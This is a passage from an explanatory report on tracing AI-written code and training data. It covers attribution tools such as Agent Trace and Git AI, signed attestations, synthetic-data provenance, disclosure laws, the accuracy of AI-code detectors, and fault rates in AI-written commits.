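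To look up a line, a tool uses Git's line history to find the commit that last changed it, opens the trace record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. The tool has to search by the line's number at that commit, which may differ from its number today.

Cursor lists four non-goals for its Agent Trace specification. Agent Trace "does not track legal ownership or copyright", doesn't cover the data that trained the model, and doesn't require a particular interface. Cursor also writes, "We don't evaluate whether AI contributions are good or bad."

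Agent Trace's formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 0.1, but Cursor's examples all use 0.1.0. A strict checker would therefore reject even the example that Cursor calls a minimal valid record. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams to assess tools that use Agent Trace, and reported early support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and from Git AI.

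### How Git AI stores attribution

Cursor left open where to keep the records and what to do with them when somebody rewrites the project's history. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, has a method for both.

Git AI relies on coding agents to report their own edits and does not try to recognise AI-written code by its style. Just before an agent changes a file, Git AI saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, on the developer's machine and counts everything that changed since the last checkpoint as human work. Just after the edit, it takes another checkpoint and counts the changes between the two as the agent's work.

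When the developer commits, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into a log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, a piece of text that Git stores separately from the commit. The log shows which lines of each file came from which session. For each session, it gives the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full conversation, which Git AI keeps outside the repository.

Git stores each note under the commit's hash, a fingerprint computed from the commit's contents and history. Any operation that changes a commit creates a new one with a different hash, and the note stays with the old one. Git AI therefore detects these operations and writes a note for the new commit, usually within a tenth of a second.

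### One line through an edit, a squash and a copy

Suppose Claude writes the line `occupied = admitted - discharged`, and Git AI marks it as Claude's. An engineer then renames one of the variables by hand. Git AI ignores automatic reformatting but counts lines that a person has edited as human-written, so the line may appear to be the engineer's own work.

*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with a different rule. It scores the similarity of the old and new versions of a changed block from 0 to 1, and keeps the AI attribution if the score is above 0.75. The score depends on matching runs of words, so one new word in a line this short could still push it below the threshold. Some people who evaluated Tracybot thought that labeling code as either human or agent was too simple when a model wrote it and a person then changed it. Agent Trace's "mixed" category would suit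 this line better.

The engineer next opens a pull request, which proposes merging commits into the main code. The engineer squashes its three commits, combining them into a single new one. If the engineer does this on their own machine, Git AI merges the three notes. If they use the button on GitHub's website, the attribution survives only if the project has set up extra automation or uses Git AI's version for teams, according to Git AI's support table.

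Squashing is common. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, examined 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each. By 2025, 39% had at least one commit that GitHub had squashed, up from 18% in 2016. In eight widely used projects that squash at least some of their changes, 35% to 65% of merged pull requests had more than one commit. Squashing such a pull request can reduce three weeks of work by several people to one change with one author and one date.

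Finally, another team copies the file into its own repository. The old commits don't exist there, so their notes don't apply, and Git lists whoever made the copy as the line's author. Git AI can track code that somebody pastes elsewhere in the same project. It can't yet track a file renamed with `git mv` or a history rewritten in bulk. A company might rewrite history this way to split one product out of a shared repository before selling it.

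In principle, a tool could reconnect the copied line to its record by hashing the copied code and searching old Agent Trace records for a matching content hash. This works only if somebody filled in that optional field and kept the records, and if the code is unchanged, because changing a single character produces a different hash.

Even a full copy of the repository can lack its notes, because Git transfers them only if somebody has configured it to, as con/serve's *Git AI* points out. A tag in the commit message is the crudest of these records, but it is always copied with the commit.

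Other losses are harder to foresee. Git AI's *Changelog* describes how Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed the names or format of their editing commands, which "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. In repositories that receive about a thousand commits an hour, developers' notes collided and some never reached the server. Git AI has fixed the tracking failures and offers a different store for very busy projects. A later reader can't see that a note is missing, because Git AI overlays its attributions on Git's ordinary line history, and without the note the line appears under a person's name.

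### Saved trace logs

If the notes survive, the hospital team can find out which session produced the bed count. The trace log would then show what the engineer had asked for and any mistakes that Claude made and corrected before the commit. Leith notes that commit histories can't show these mistakes. Having a record of them makes trace logs useful to research auditors too.

The relevant part of a log can be hard to find. One session may cover several unrelated tasks, and the prompt just before an edit may be only "go ahead". Tracybot therefore stores that prompt together with the planning that preceded it. For Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, it keeps up to five earlier prompts that changed no files, so it would lose a plan made before those. In a survey, 21 of 24 people gave this arrangement at least four out of six for how clearly it shows a developer's intent. They judged it from screenshots,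 and nobody has yet tested whether it helps people understand inherited code.

A summary of a session log is easier to read than the full log but less reliable. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports on software written under nuclear quality rules, with session logs linked to each change. AI-written summaries of those logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". Extra instructions to preserve important decisions can help, but a team that keeps only the summary can't check it against the original log.

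Full logs take up space and can expose private information. Some of Tracybot's evaluators also worried that managers would use the logs to monitor developers. Git AI's platform lets only the person who created a session read the raw transcript. This protects engineers while they're employed, but it could leave the hospital team with links it can't open.

### Signed attestations and bills of materials

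The holder of an ordinary log can edit it without leaving a trace, but a digital signature makes later changes detectable. An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made. The open framework in-toto produces one for each step of a process, including hashes of the step's input and output files. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that nobody has altered the statement and that it describes the file they have.

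*Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, defines an in-toto attestation for AI-written commits. The attestation records the model, the agent's instructions, whether a human approved the result, and the human share of the work. Signing the attestation doesn't make it true. If a developer claims a human share of 0.8 for code that a model wrote alone, the signature preserves that false number.

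A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Adoption is low, partly because somebody has to update the list whenever the product changes. Suppliers write most of these lists themselves.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype training platform that records a model's provenance itself instead of leaving that to the supplier. An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and some settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, and hashes every input and output. It then signs an in-toto attestation and a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. A customer can later upload a file to check whether it matches the one the platform recorded.

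The recording took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The main drawback is that engineers can't run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to bypass the recording. They can choose only among approved classification and regression jobs.

With such a record, the hospital team could prove that its forecasting model came from this exact file of 40,000 notes, but the record would not show who had labelled the notes. The platform checks a dataset's structure but not its quality, so a well-formed file of wrong labels would pass. Anyone who stole the platform's signing key could also forge records.

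### What a synthetic data item needs

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, set out what a dataset's makers should keep if anyone is to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. They describe a chain:

source → generated item → dataset version → training run → behaviour.

If the makers don't record one of these links, several different histories fit the surviving files equally well.

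Chang and Zhu applied this in October to a private set of synthetic Japanese recordings of care workers handing over to the next shift. People had written 32 scenarios, called seeds, which models turned into notes, checklists of facts and dialogue. Software then voiced the dialogue. They audited 113 recordings, about an hour and a half in all. Every recording was correctly linked to its transcript, note and checklist, but much of the generation history was missing.

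| Information to keep | Why a later team needs it | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Source seed | To keep versions of one scenario out of both training and test data | Present, though one combined file hid some seeds |
| Generator model and version | To find everything that a faulty version made | Names without a dated version |
| Prompts | To see what the model had to do | No version for the prompt behind one automatic check |
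| Code and speech software | To trace errors in processing or sound | Missing for individual recordings |
| Filters and checks | To know what the makers tested and removed | No record of the speech-recognition check for a later batch |
| Hash or fixed dataset version | To confirm that this is the same data | Present |

A model name without a date is a floating alias, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. Two outputs recorded under the same model name may therefore come from different models. Agent Trace has this weakness too, since one of Cursor's own examples identifies the model only as "openai/gpt-4o".

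The audit also shows why "labels reviewed" means little on the hospital's dataset. Human reviewers had judged 75 of the recordings, one reviewer per recording, but only on whether the speech was realistic, not on whether the accompanying note was right. When people separately checked 12 of the notes, they changed eight. The 12 weren't chosen at random, so this isn't an error rate for the dataset. A record marked only "reviewed" would have hidden the difference between the two checks.

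Even perfect records of this kind would trace material back only as far as the model that generated it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on a model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the makers of most leading models keep their training data secret.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether and how they used synthetic data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, report that lawmakers weakened the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary" after objections to the bill. OpenAI's summary is short and includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google's is similarly brief, and Anthropic's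 is the most detailed of the three. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using a standard template. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

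Article 50(2) of the same law requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty took effect for new systems on August 2, 2026. An amendment adopted in June gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, so both new and existing systems now have to comply. The law firm Cobalt notes that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before August 2.

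Ordinary cropping and compression destroy many marks. Marking may also damage training data. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained on many watermarked images could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the subject. The paper discusses keeping two versions of a dataset and removing machine-readable marks from the training version, but an inheriting team is more likely to receive that version.

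None of these rules would let the hospital identify which of its labels came from a model. The two summaries describe a developer's training data as a whole, and a one-word label such as "dementia" is too short to contain a watermark.

### The case against disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training-data disclosure contain three fallacies. One is a specification gap, where the information a law requires can't serve the law's purpose. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on their book needs a way to query the training data, which no current law provides. Someone who wants to know whether a dataset represents the population needs a large random sample of the dataset.

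The enforcement gap is about whether anyone makes developers comply and checks what they publish. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure to American food labels, which inspired many of these proposals. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped random sampling. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and a violation would probably cost at most $2,500. A frank summary could expose a developer to a copyright or privacy suit that costs far more, so developers may save money by not publishing one.

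Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Most people can't interpret a list of data sources, and they have few alternatives if every good model was built in much the same way.

The bill's supporters in the California Assembly argued that people can't make informed purchases without knowing what data trained a product, and that the law required very little. The EU's rules also partly address the objection about enforcement, with a standard template and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 50. The objection about impact seems weaker for business customers than for the public. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can employ someone who understands their answers, and it can refuse to sign. The specification gap would remain, because the hospital needs to know about the particular dataset it is buying. A contract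 can require that information more precisely than either law does.

### Why new records can't repair old work

For new code, line-level attribution with full transcripts is probably the most useful record for the effort, if the organisation controls the transcripts and configures the tool so that attribution survives when commits are squashed. A plain tag is worth adding as a backup. Makers of synthetic data should store a dated model version, the prompt, the seed and the result of each check with every item. Signed training records suit models whose buyers have reason to distrust the seller, if the seller can accept a restricted platform.

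All of these depend on recording the work as it happens. If the hospital team installed Git AI tomorrow, it would track only new edits, and the older code would stay attributed to the two engineers. Signing the "labels reviewed" note now would prove only the note's wording as of December 2026.

The team could still investigate and write down its conclusions, but it should keep them separate from records made at the time. Chang and Zhu imagine two datasets with identical files. In one, the named source generated a given item, while in the other, a different source generated it and somebody attached the name later. Unless the record distinguishes "generated from" from "labelled afterwards", no later analysis can tell the two cases apart. For most of the hospital's old code, the accurate entry in Agent Trace's contributor field would be "unknown".

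## Finding out afterwards what was made by AI

A team without reliable provenance records can try to find out where its code came from by searching the project's history for traces left by AI tools, comparing the code with known sources, or running a detector that looks for statistical signs of AI writing. With the methods available in late 2026, a team can make a reasonable estimate of how much of a large codebase was made with AI, but it usually can't show that a particular file was made without it.

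### Traces that tools leave

Besides adding co-author lines to commits, coding agents may appear as the author or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes a search of 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace. The coding platform Replit had left the words "Generated by Replit" in 385,668 commit messages. The coding tool Aider adds its name in brackets after the developer's, and the search found 25,215 such commits by 355 developers. A search for bot accounts alone would have missed both groups.

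*Agentic Much?* (2026) uses a list of traces left by more than 50 agents, and notes that users can turn off all of these traces. A team should therefore also look for the files that configure these tools, such as CLAUDE.md. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories with such files, and 1,346 of them had no commit marked as AI-co-authored. Somebody had at least prepared to use an AI tool in those 1,346 repositories, but the commit history doesn't show whether or where they used it.

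A project in formal mathematics suggests how much a trace search can miss. Language models generated all of its formal proof code and all 2,778 of its commits, but *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that only 788 commits (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. At first the agents ran in the developers' own terminals and committed under whatever name Git had stored on the machine. The developers set up separate accounts and co-author lines only later, so a trace search would be especially likely to miss the early work that the rest depends on.

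Missed commits also distort research, because many studies of AI-written code, including studies of its faults, use traces to find their samples. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), for example, counts every commit without a trace as a non-agent commit. Suppose a share *c* of the unmarked commits had AI help, and the marked ones are typical of AI work. The measured difference between the two groups is then 1 − *c* times the real difference. If 47% of the unmarked commits had AI help, as in the earlier kernel example, the measured difference would be about half the real one.

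### Matching code against known sources

A different kind of search looks for existing code that a fragment resembles. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for this called SourceTracker. It turns code into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that a fragment and the file it came from get similar lists. A database can then quickly find the 100 closest files, even in a very large collection.

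An older method called Winnowing ranks those 100 candidates. It strips out comments and spaces, computes a hash for every overlapping run of five characters, and keeps a selection of the hashes as the code's fingerprint. Candidates that share more of their fingerprint with the fragment rank higher.

Gurioli and colleagues tested the combination on 100,000 pieces of public code. They cut out fragments, replaced some of the repeated names in half of them, and searched for the originals. Each search scored 1 point if the true source came first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. They measured fragment length in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a name or a bracket. The average score was 68.9% of the maximum for fragments of 30 tokens (just under four lines) and 89.6% for 60 tokens (about six and a half lines). OLMoTrace, a tool that looks for exact matches, scored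 only 44.3% on 60-token fragments with replaced names, because every new name interrupts the match.

A match doesn't show that a model wrote the code, since a person could have copied the same file. A match is more useful for the copyright worry behind NetBSD's rule on tainted code. The Stack v2, the collection that Gurioli and colleagues used, records each file's repository and any licence found in it, so a team can check whether it may use the code. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because the original may be in training data that nobody outside the model's company can search. The test fragments also came straight from the collection, and real model output may differ more from its sources.

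### How a code detector works

A detector needs only the file itself. Many detectors give the whole file a single score, which works poorly if a model wrote one function and a person wrote the rest. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores each token separately.

They started with a small language model trained on code. Such a model reads a file one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Xu and colleagues adapted it in two ways, training one version further on about 6,000 AI-written files and the other on about 6,000 human-written files. If the AI version gives the next token a probability of *a* and the human version gives it *h*, the token's score is the log-likelihood ratio

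*r* = log *a* − log *h*.

Suppose the AI version gives the next token, the variable name `occupied`, a probability of 0.6 and the human version gives it 0.3. The score is log 2, or about 0.69, which is evidence for AI. If the probabilities were swapped, the score would be −0.69. A closing bracket scores about zero if both versions give it a probability close to 1. The detector uses two versions because a lot of code is predictable whoever writes it. The human version couldn't distinguish AI files from human ones by itself, but subtracting its score raised the share of AI-involved files that the detector found from 18.9% to 47.1%.

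The detector scores a line or file by averaging its token scores. It flags a file if the average is above a threshold, which Xu and colleagues chose so that about 1% of human-written files would exceed it. The threshold for whole files was only 0.0116, so the tokens need to be just over 1% more likely, on average, under the AI version. Each token is very weak evidence, and the detector needs many of them.

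A small amount of AI code in a human-written file is therefore hard to find. If AI code averages 0.05 per token and human code averages −0.01, a file that is one-tenth AI code averages −0.004, well below the threshold. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues added a small network that processes blocks of eight lines along with their neighbours, estimates whether each block contains AI code, and averages the estimates over the file.

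They tested both scoring methods on 11,773 AI-involved files and 2,541 human-written ones. The table shows the share of AI-involved files that each method detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| What the model did | Average over tokens | With the block network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a whole file from a description, using a model from the detector's training data | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Did the same, using a model the detector had never seen | 80.1% | 82.6% |
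| Read a human file and wrote its own version | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Refactored parts of a human file | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| Filled gaps inside a human file | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Plain average of the six | 47.1% | 48.4% |

The best competing detector averaged 36.1%, compared with about 48% for this one. The 48% average gives equal weight to each kind of AI involvement, but they won't be equally common in a real repository. If engineers mostly used an assistant to fill in functions, this detector would find a much smaller share of the affected files. In the media player dispute described in *Agent or Human?*, the contributor admitted only to using autocompletion, which is close to the kind of help this detector finds least often.

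Its false-positive rate seems more dependable. Xu and colleagues also ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI assistance was rare. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them, depending on how the scores were combined. The rate was higher for some languages. One version that used 16-line blocks flagged 4.3% of the files in Dart, a language for building apps, but the sample had only 255 Dart files.

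The detector did much worse on single lines. Using a separate threshold for lines, it wrongly marked 17.3% of the lines in the same old files as AI-written. At that rate, it would highlight more than 10,000 of the hospital repository's 60,000 lines even if people had written all of them. A tool that highlights AI-written lines is therefore much less reliable than one that flags whole files, because errors on individual lines can average out across a file.

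Xu and colleagues call their results an upper bound because they used few models and prompts to make the test files. The detector also relies heavily on comments. With comments removed, the share of AI-involved files found by averaging over tokens fell from 47.1% to 21.4%, so a routine clean-up that removes comments from the hospital's code could hide much of the evidence.

### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar code

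Some published results look far better than these. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.971 on 100,000 test samples for a detector trained on simple features such as indentation and the share of blank lines. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. But the test samples came from the same benchmark as the training samples, and running an automatic formatter over the code would erase many of the features the detector used.

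Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on less familiar code in *AICD Bench*, a benchmark of about 2 million samples in nine programming languages, written by people and by 77 models. For the basic task of telling human from AI code, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software. They reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising AI code and for recognising human code.

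| Test code | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of software | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar kind of software | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of software | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of software | 0.21 |

The best trained detector scored 0.43 over the whole test, below the 0.46 from random guessing. Scores fell much more when the kind of software changed than when the programming language did. The detectors had learned the habits of puzzle solutions, such as the heading `class Solution`, which are little help in judging research code or business software. Some human-written samples were labelled AI by every detector, but no AI sample was labelled human by all of them. For the hospital team, this suggests that an unsuitable detector could easily mislabel the two engineers' own code as AI-generated.

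Xu and colleagues' detector had the same weakness. On DroidCollection, an outside benchmark, the version that scores lines found 14.5% of AI-involved samples at a 1% false-positive rate. After training on examples from that benchmark, it found 94.0%.

In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) argues that detectors also go out of date as new models replace the ones they learned from. He tested two well-known detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, on 18 human-written programs and 126 AI-written ones. Both had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.00 against every model. Djire treated human-written code as the positive class, so the F1 score of 0.00 means that the detectors failed to recognise the human programs, because they called almost everything AI. With AI code as the positive class, the same answers would have given an F1 score of about 0.67.

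The study is good evidence that a useless detector can have high accuracy, but weak evidence that detectors get worse as new models appear. To show this, Djire would have had to test a detector on several generations of models. The AI-generated programs came from a dataset published in early 2024, the same year as the papers on the two detectors, and included output from older models such as StarCoder and Code Llama. Xu and colleagues' result with unseen models suggests the opposite, although those models were similar in age to the ones in the training data. On this evidence, a mismatch in the kind of code is a better-established problem than the arrival of new models.

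Another option is to ask a general-purpose chatbot, but its accuracy can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Djire's test, GPT-5-mini had F1 scores from 0.75 to 0.95 when he only asked whether AI had written a program. When he told it to consider the program's names and purpose first, its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40. This makes the method hard to rely on without first testing the exact wording.

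### What the flags mean in a large codebase

Suppose a company inherits 100,000 files, 20,000 of them AI-involved, and runs a detector with a sensitivity of 48% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-involved | 9,600 | 10,400 | 20,000 |
| Human-written | 800 | 79,200 | 80,000 |
| Total | 10,400 | 89,600 | 100,000 |

About 92% of the flags are correct, but the detector misses more than half of the AI-involved files. Before running it, the company would have given any file a 20% chance of being AI-involved. For a file with no flag, that chance falls only to 11.6%.

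The detector does worse if the AI code is mostly short passages inside human-written files. With a sensitivity of 11.2%, it finds 2,240 of the 20,000 AI-involved files and still flags 800 human ones. Only 74% of the flags are correct, and 18.3% of the unflagged files are AI-involved, so the company can learn almost nothing from the lack of a flag.

This is a serious problem for the exclusion view, because a company that removed every flagged file would keep 10,400 AI-involved files and throw out 800 human ones. A detector is more useful for deciding which files to read first. In the better case, reading about a tenth of the files would cover nearly half of the AI-involved ones, which helps if those files turn out to need more attention.

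### Estimating the total

The company can still estimate how many of its files are AI-involved, because it only needs to know how many mistakes the detector makes, not where it makes them. Let *p* now be the true share of AI-involved files, with *s* and *f* again the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The share of files that the detector flags is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* − *f* = *p*(*s* − *f*), and so

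*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, the detector flags 10.4% of the files. The estimate is (0.104 − 0.01) / (0.48 − 0.01) = 0.20, which is correct, although the company still can't identify the other 10,400 files. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The company could scan a random sample of 1,000 files instead of all of them, which would give an estimate of 20% with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Errors in *s* and *f* matter more, and a larger sample doesn't reduce them. If the detector's sensitivity on this code is actually 30%, the same 10.4% of flags means that 32% of the files are AI-involved. The formula also becomes unreliable as *s* approaches *f*, because the detector then flags AI and human files at nearly the same rate.

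A team should therefore measure both rates on its own code if it can. The hospital team could run the detector on files that the two engineers finished before they started using the assistant, and take the share it flags as *f*. It could estimate *s* from files with changes attributed to the assistant in the history. This estimate may be too high, since the engineers may have labelled mainly the commits where the assistant wrote most of the code. If so, the team would underestimate the share of AI-involved files.

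### How much of the web contains AI text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied this kind of correction to 5.1 million web pages. The pages came from 71 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, dated from January 2019 to August 2026. Common Crawl is an archive that many AI developers use for training data. The researchers estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

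The correction made a large difference. Visokay and colleagues' main detector was an open model from Pangram, with a threshold that gave 1% false positives on labelled English test data. They also ran it on web pages saved before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Simply counting flags would therefore have overstated how many pages contained AI text, especially among the bilingual ones. To correct for this, they estimated separate false-positive rates for pages of different languages, lengths and types of site, and combined the results in a statistical model.

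AI text is much less common on some parts of the web than on others:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other well-linked sites link to it. The most central group includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, while the least central is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The gap between them hardly changed when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and type of address. The two least central of their six groups accounted for about four-fifths of the overall increase since the end of 2021.

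The estimate is less certain than its stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. Old snapshots can supply a false-positive rate, but no comparable set of web pages is known to be AI-written, so Visokay and colleagues took the detector's sensitivity from test collections, where it ranged from 66% to 100% on English text. Much of the AI text in those collections came from older models. If newer models are harder to detect, the true share is higher than 24%. A second detector, Binoculars, added little because the fitted model estimated that its sensitivity on web pages was close to its false-positive rate.

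Better detectors exist for longer prose. Pangram's commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. A flag from it would be strong evidence about a similar page, but weaker evidence about other kinds of writing, for which nobody has measured the false-positive rate. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote.

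Someone assembling a training corpus may not need to judge individual pages. Instead of using a cut-off date, they can favour government and university sites, which should lower the share of AI text and any effect it has on models trained on the corpus, though the collection will be narrower.

No such detector can identify which of the hospital's 40,000 labels came from AI. The open Pangram model needs at least 50 words, and most of the labels are a single word. If a clinician and a model both choose "dementia", their labels are identical, so a detector that sees only the label must flag both or neither. Its sensitivity then equals its false-positive rate for that label, and the correction would require dividing by zero.

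## Faults in inherited AI-written code

Finding out which files the assistant wrote would help the hospital team only if AI-written code had more faults than human-written code, or faults that need different checks. Evidence from code that developers accepted into real projects suggests that any average difference is modest. AI-written code may need somewhat more bug fixes, but studies disagree, and the results vary widely between projects.

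### Faults in 302,579 labelled commits

Liu and colleagues looked for faults in commits that named an AI assistant. They searched GitHub's public records from January 2024 to March 2026 for an AI tool's name in the account, the author's name or email address, or a co-author line. They kept repositories with at least 100 stars, then searched each one's full history in the same way. They narrowed the sample to five assistants (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) and to production code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which left 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories.

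They then compared static analysis results from before and after each commit to find the faults it had introduced. They matched faults by type, message and approximate position, because new lines push old faults further down a file. Finally, they searched the latest version of the repository for each introduced fault, using its type and the surrounding code because its line number might have changed.

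| Type of fault | Faults introduced | Share of all faults | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Any | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

A code smell makes code harder to maintain but doesn't necessarily break it. The most common one was broad exception handling, where a program catches every kind of error, often without reporting it. In the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote code that silently ignored any failure to load a data file. In the hospital's system, the same kind of error handling could hide a broken feed of admissions while the system kept producing forecasts.

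The share of commits that introduced at least one fault ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though the difference may partly reflect what people use each tool for. The number of faults overstates the number of mistakes, because if a model omits one definition, the analyser can report a fault everywhere the name appears. Most of the 28,931 correctness faults were undefined names, and all of them came from 1,650 commits, an average of more than 17 per commit. Two of the researchers checked 99 faults by hand and judged that about 86% were real.

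The same commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced. They introduced about 1.5 times as many security faults as they removed.

A team that inherits AI-written code inherits only the faults that nobody has removed. Of the 464,900 faults that Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version, or about one for every three labelled commits. Older faults survived at about the same rate as recent ones (22.8% of those more than nine months old and 21.3% of those less than three months old). This may be because developers fix a fault within weeks or not at all. Another possible reason is that the search covered every branch of each repository, so some of the recent faults counted as gone may have been in experiments that were never merged into the main code.

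### Why labelled commits may not be typical

These results describe only code that carries an AI label, and how often code is labeled depends heavily on the tool. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. OpenAI's Codex opened about 87% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, a widely used research dataset, but it rarely leaves a trace in commits. Codex isn't among the five assistants that Liu and colleagues studied.

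Agents that researchers find through pull requests, such as Codex, seem to work mostly on new features, while those they find through commits seem to do mostly maintenance. These two kinds of work probably lead to different faults, so a sample from one source may be a poor guide to faults in the other.

People's labelling habits also add a bias, but its direction is unknown. As with the kernel's tags, labelled code may look better than the rest because careless developers leave the label out. But Schreiber and Tippe (2025) warn in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that comments crediting an AI tool may come disproportionately from students and less experienced programmers, which would make labelled code look worse.

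Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT". A security scanner found at least one recognised type of weakness in 861 of 7,117 files, or 12.1%. Among files credited to ChatGPT and Copilot, the two tools with sizeable samples, the rate was 16% to 19% for Python and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first weakness was typically 43 lines further down, so people may have written some of the faulty code. They did not compare the files with human-written code, and the models are now nearly three years old.

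### Comparisons with human-written code

Liu and colleagues didn't compare the AI commits they studied with human ones either. They argued that any supposedly human sample would contain unlabelled AI code, which could bias the comparison. Their 9.1% figure therefore can't show whether AI-written code is better or worse than human-written code.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, partly avoided this problem by using older code for comparison. They also searched for comments that credited an AI tool, then identified the function or file each comment referred to. They matched each function or file with up to two pieces of code from before the project's first known use of AI. The matches were from the same repository, in the same language and, where possible, close in location and length.

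*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agents' commits with other commits from the same period. It followed the lines added in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, recording when a later commit changed each line and whether that commit was a bug fix. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) similarly traced 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 repositories. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) worked backwards from bug fixes to the commits that had caused the bugs.

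| Study | Measure | AI-written code compared with human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Scanner alerts per 1,000 lines | Lower: 10.04 against 13.56 |
| Mao and colleagues | High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | About equal: 0.514 against 0.520 |
| Xia and Miller | High-severity security findings per changed line | 51% higher |
| Xia and Miller | Rate of later changes of any kind | No clear difference |
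| Xia and Miller | Rate of later corrections, mostly bug fixes | 49% higher |
| Rahman and colleagues | Rate of later changes of any kind | 17% lower if every pull request counts equally |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Share of pull requests that caused a bug | Slightly lower |

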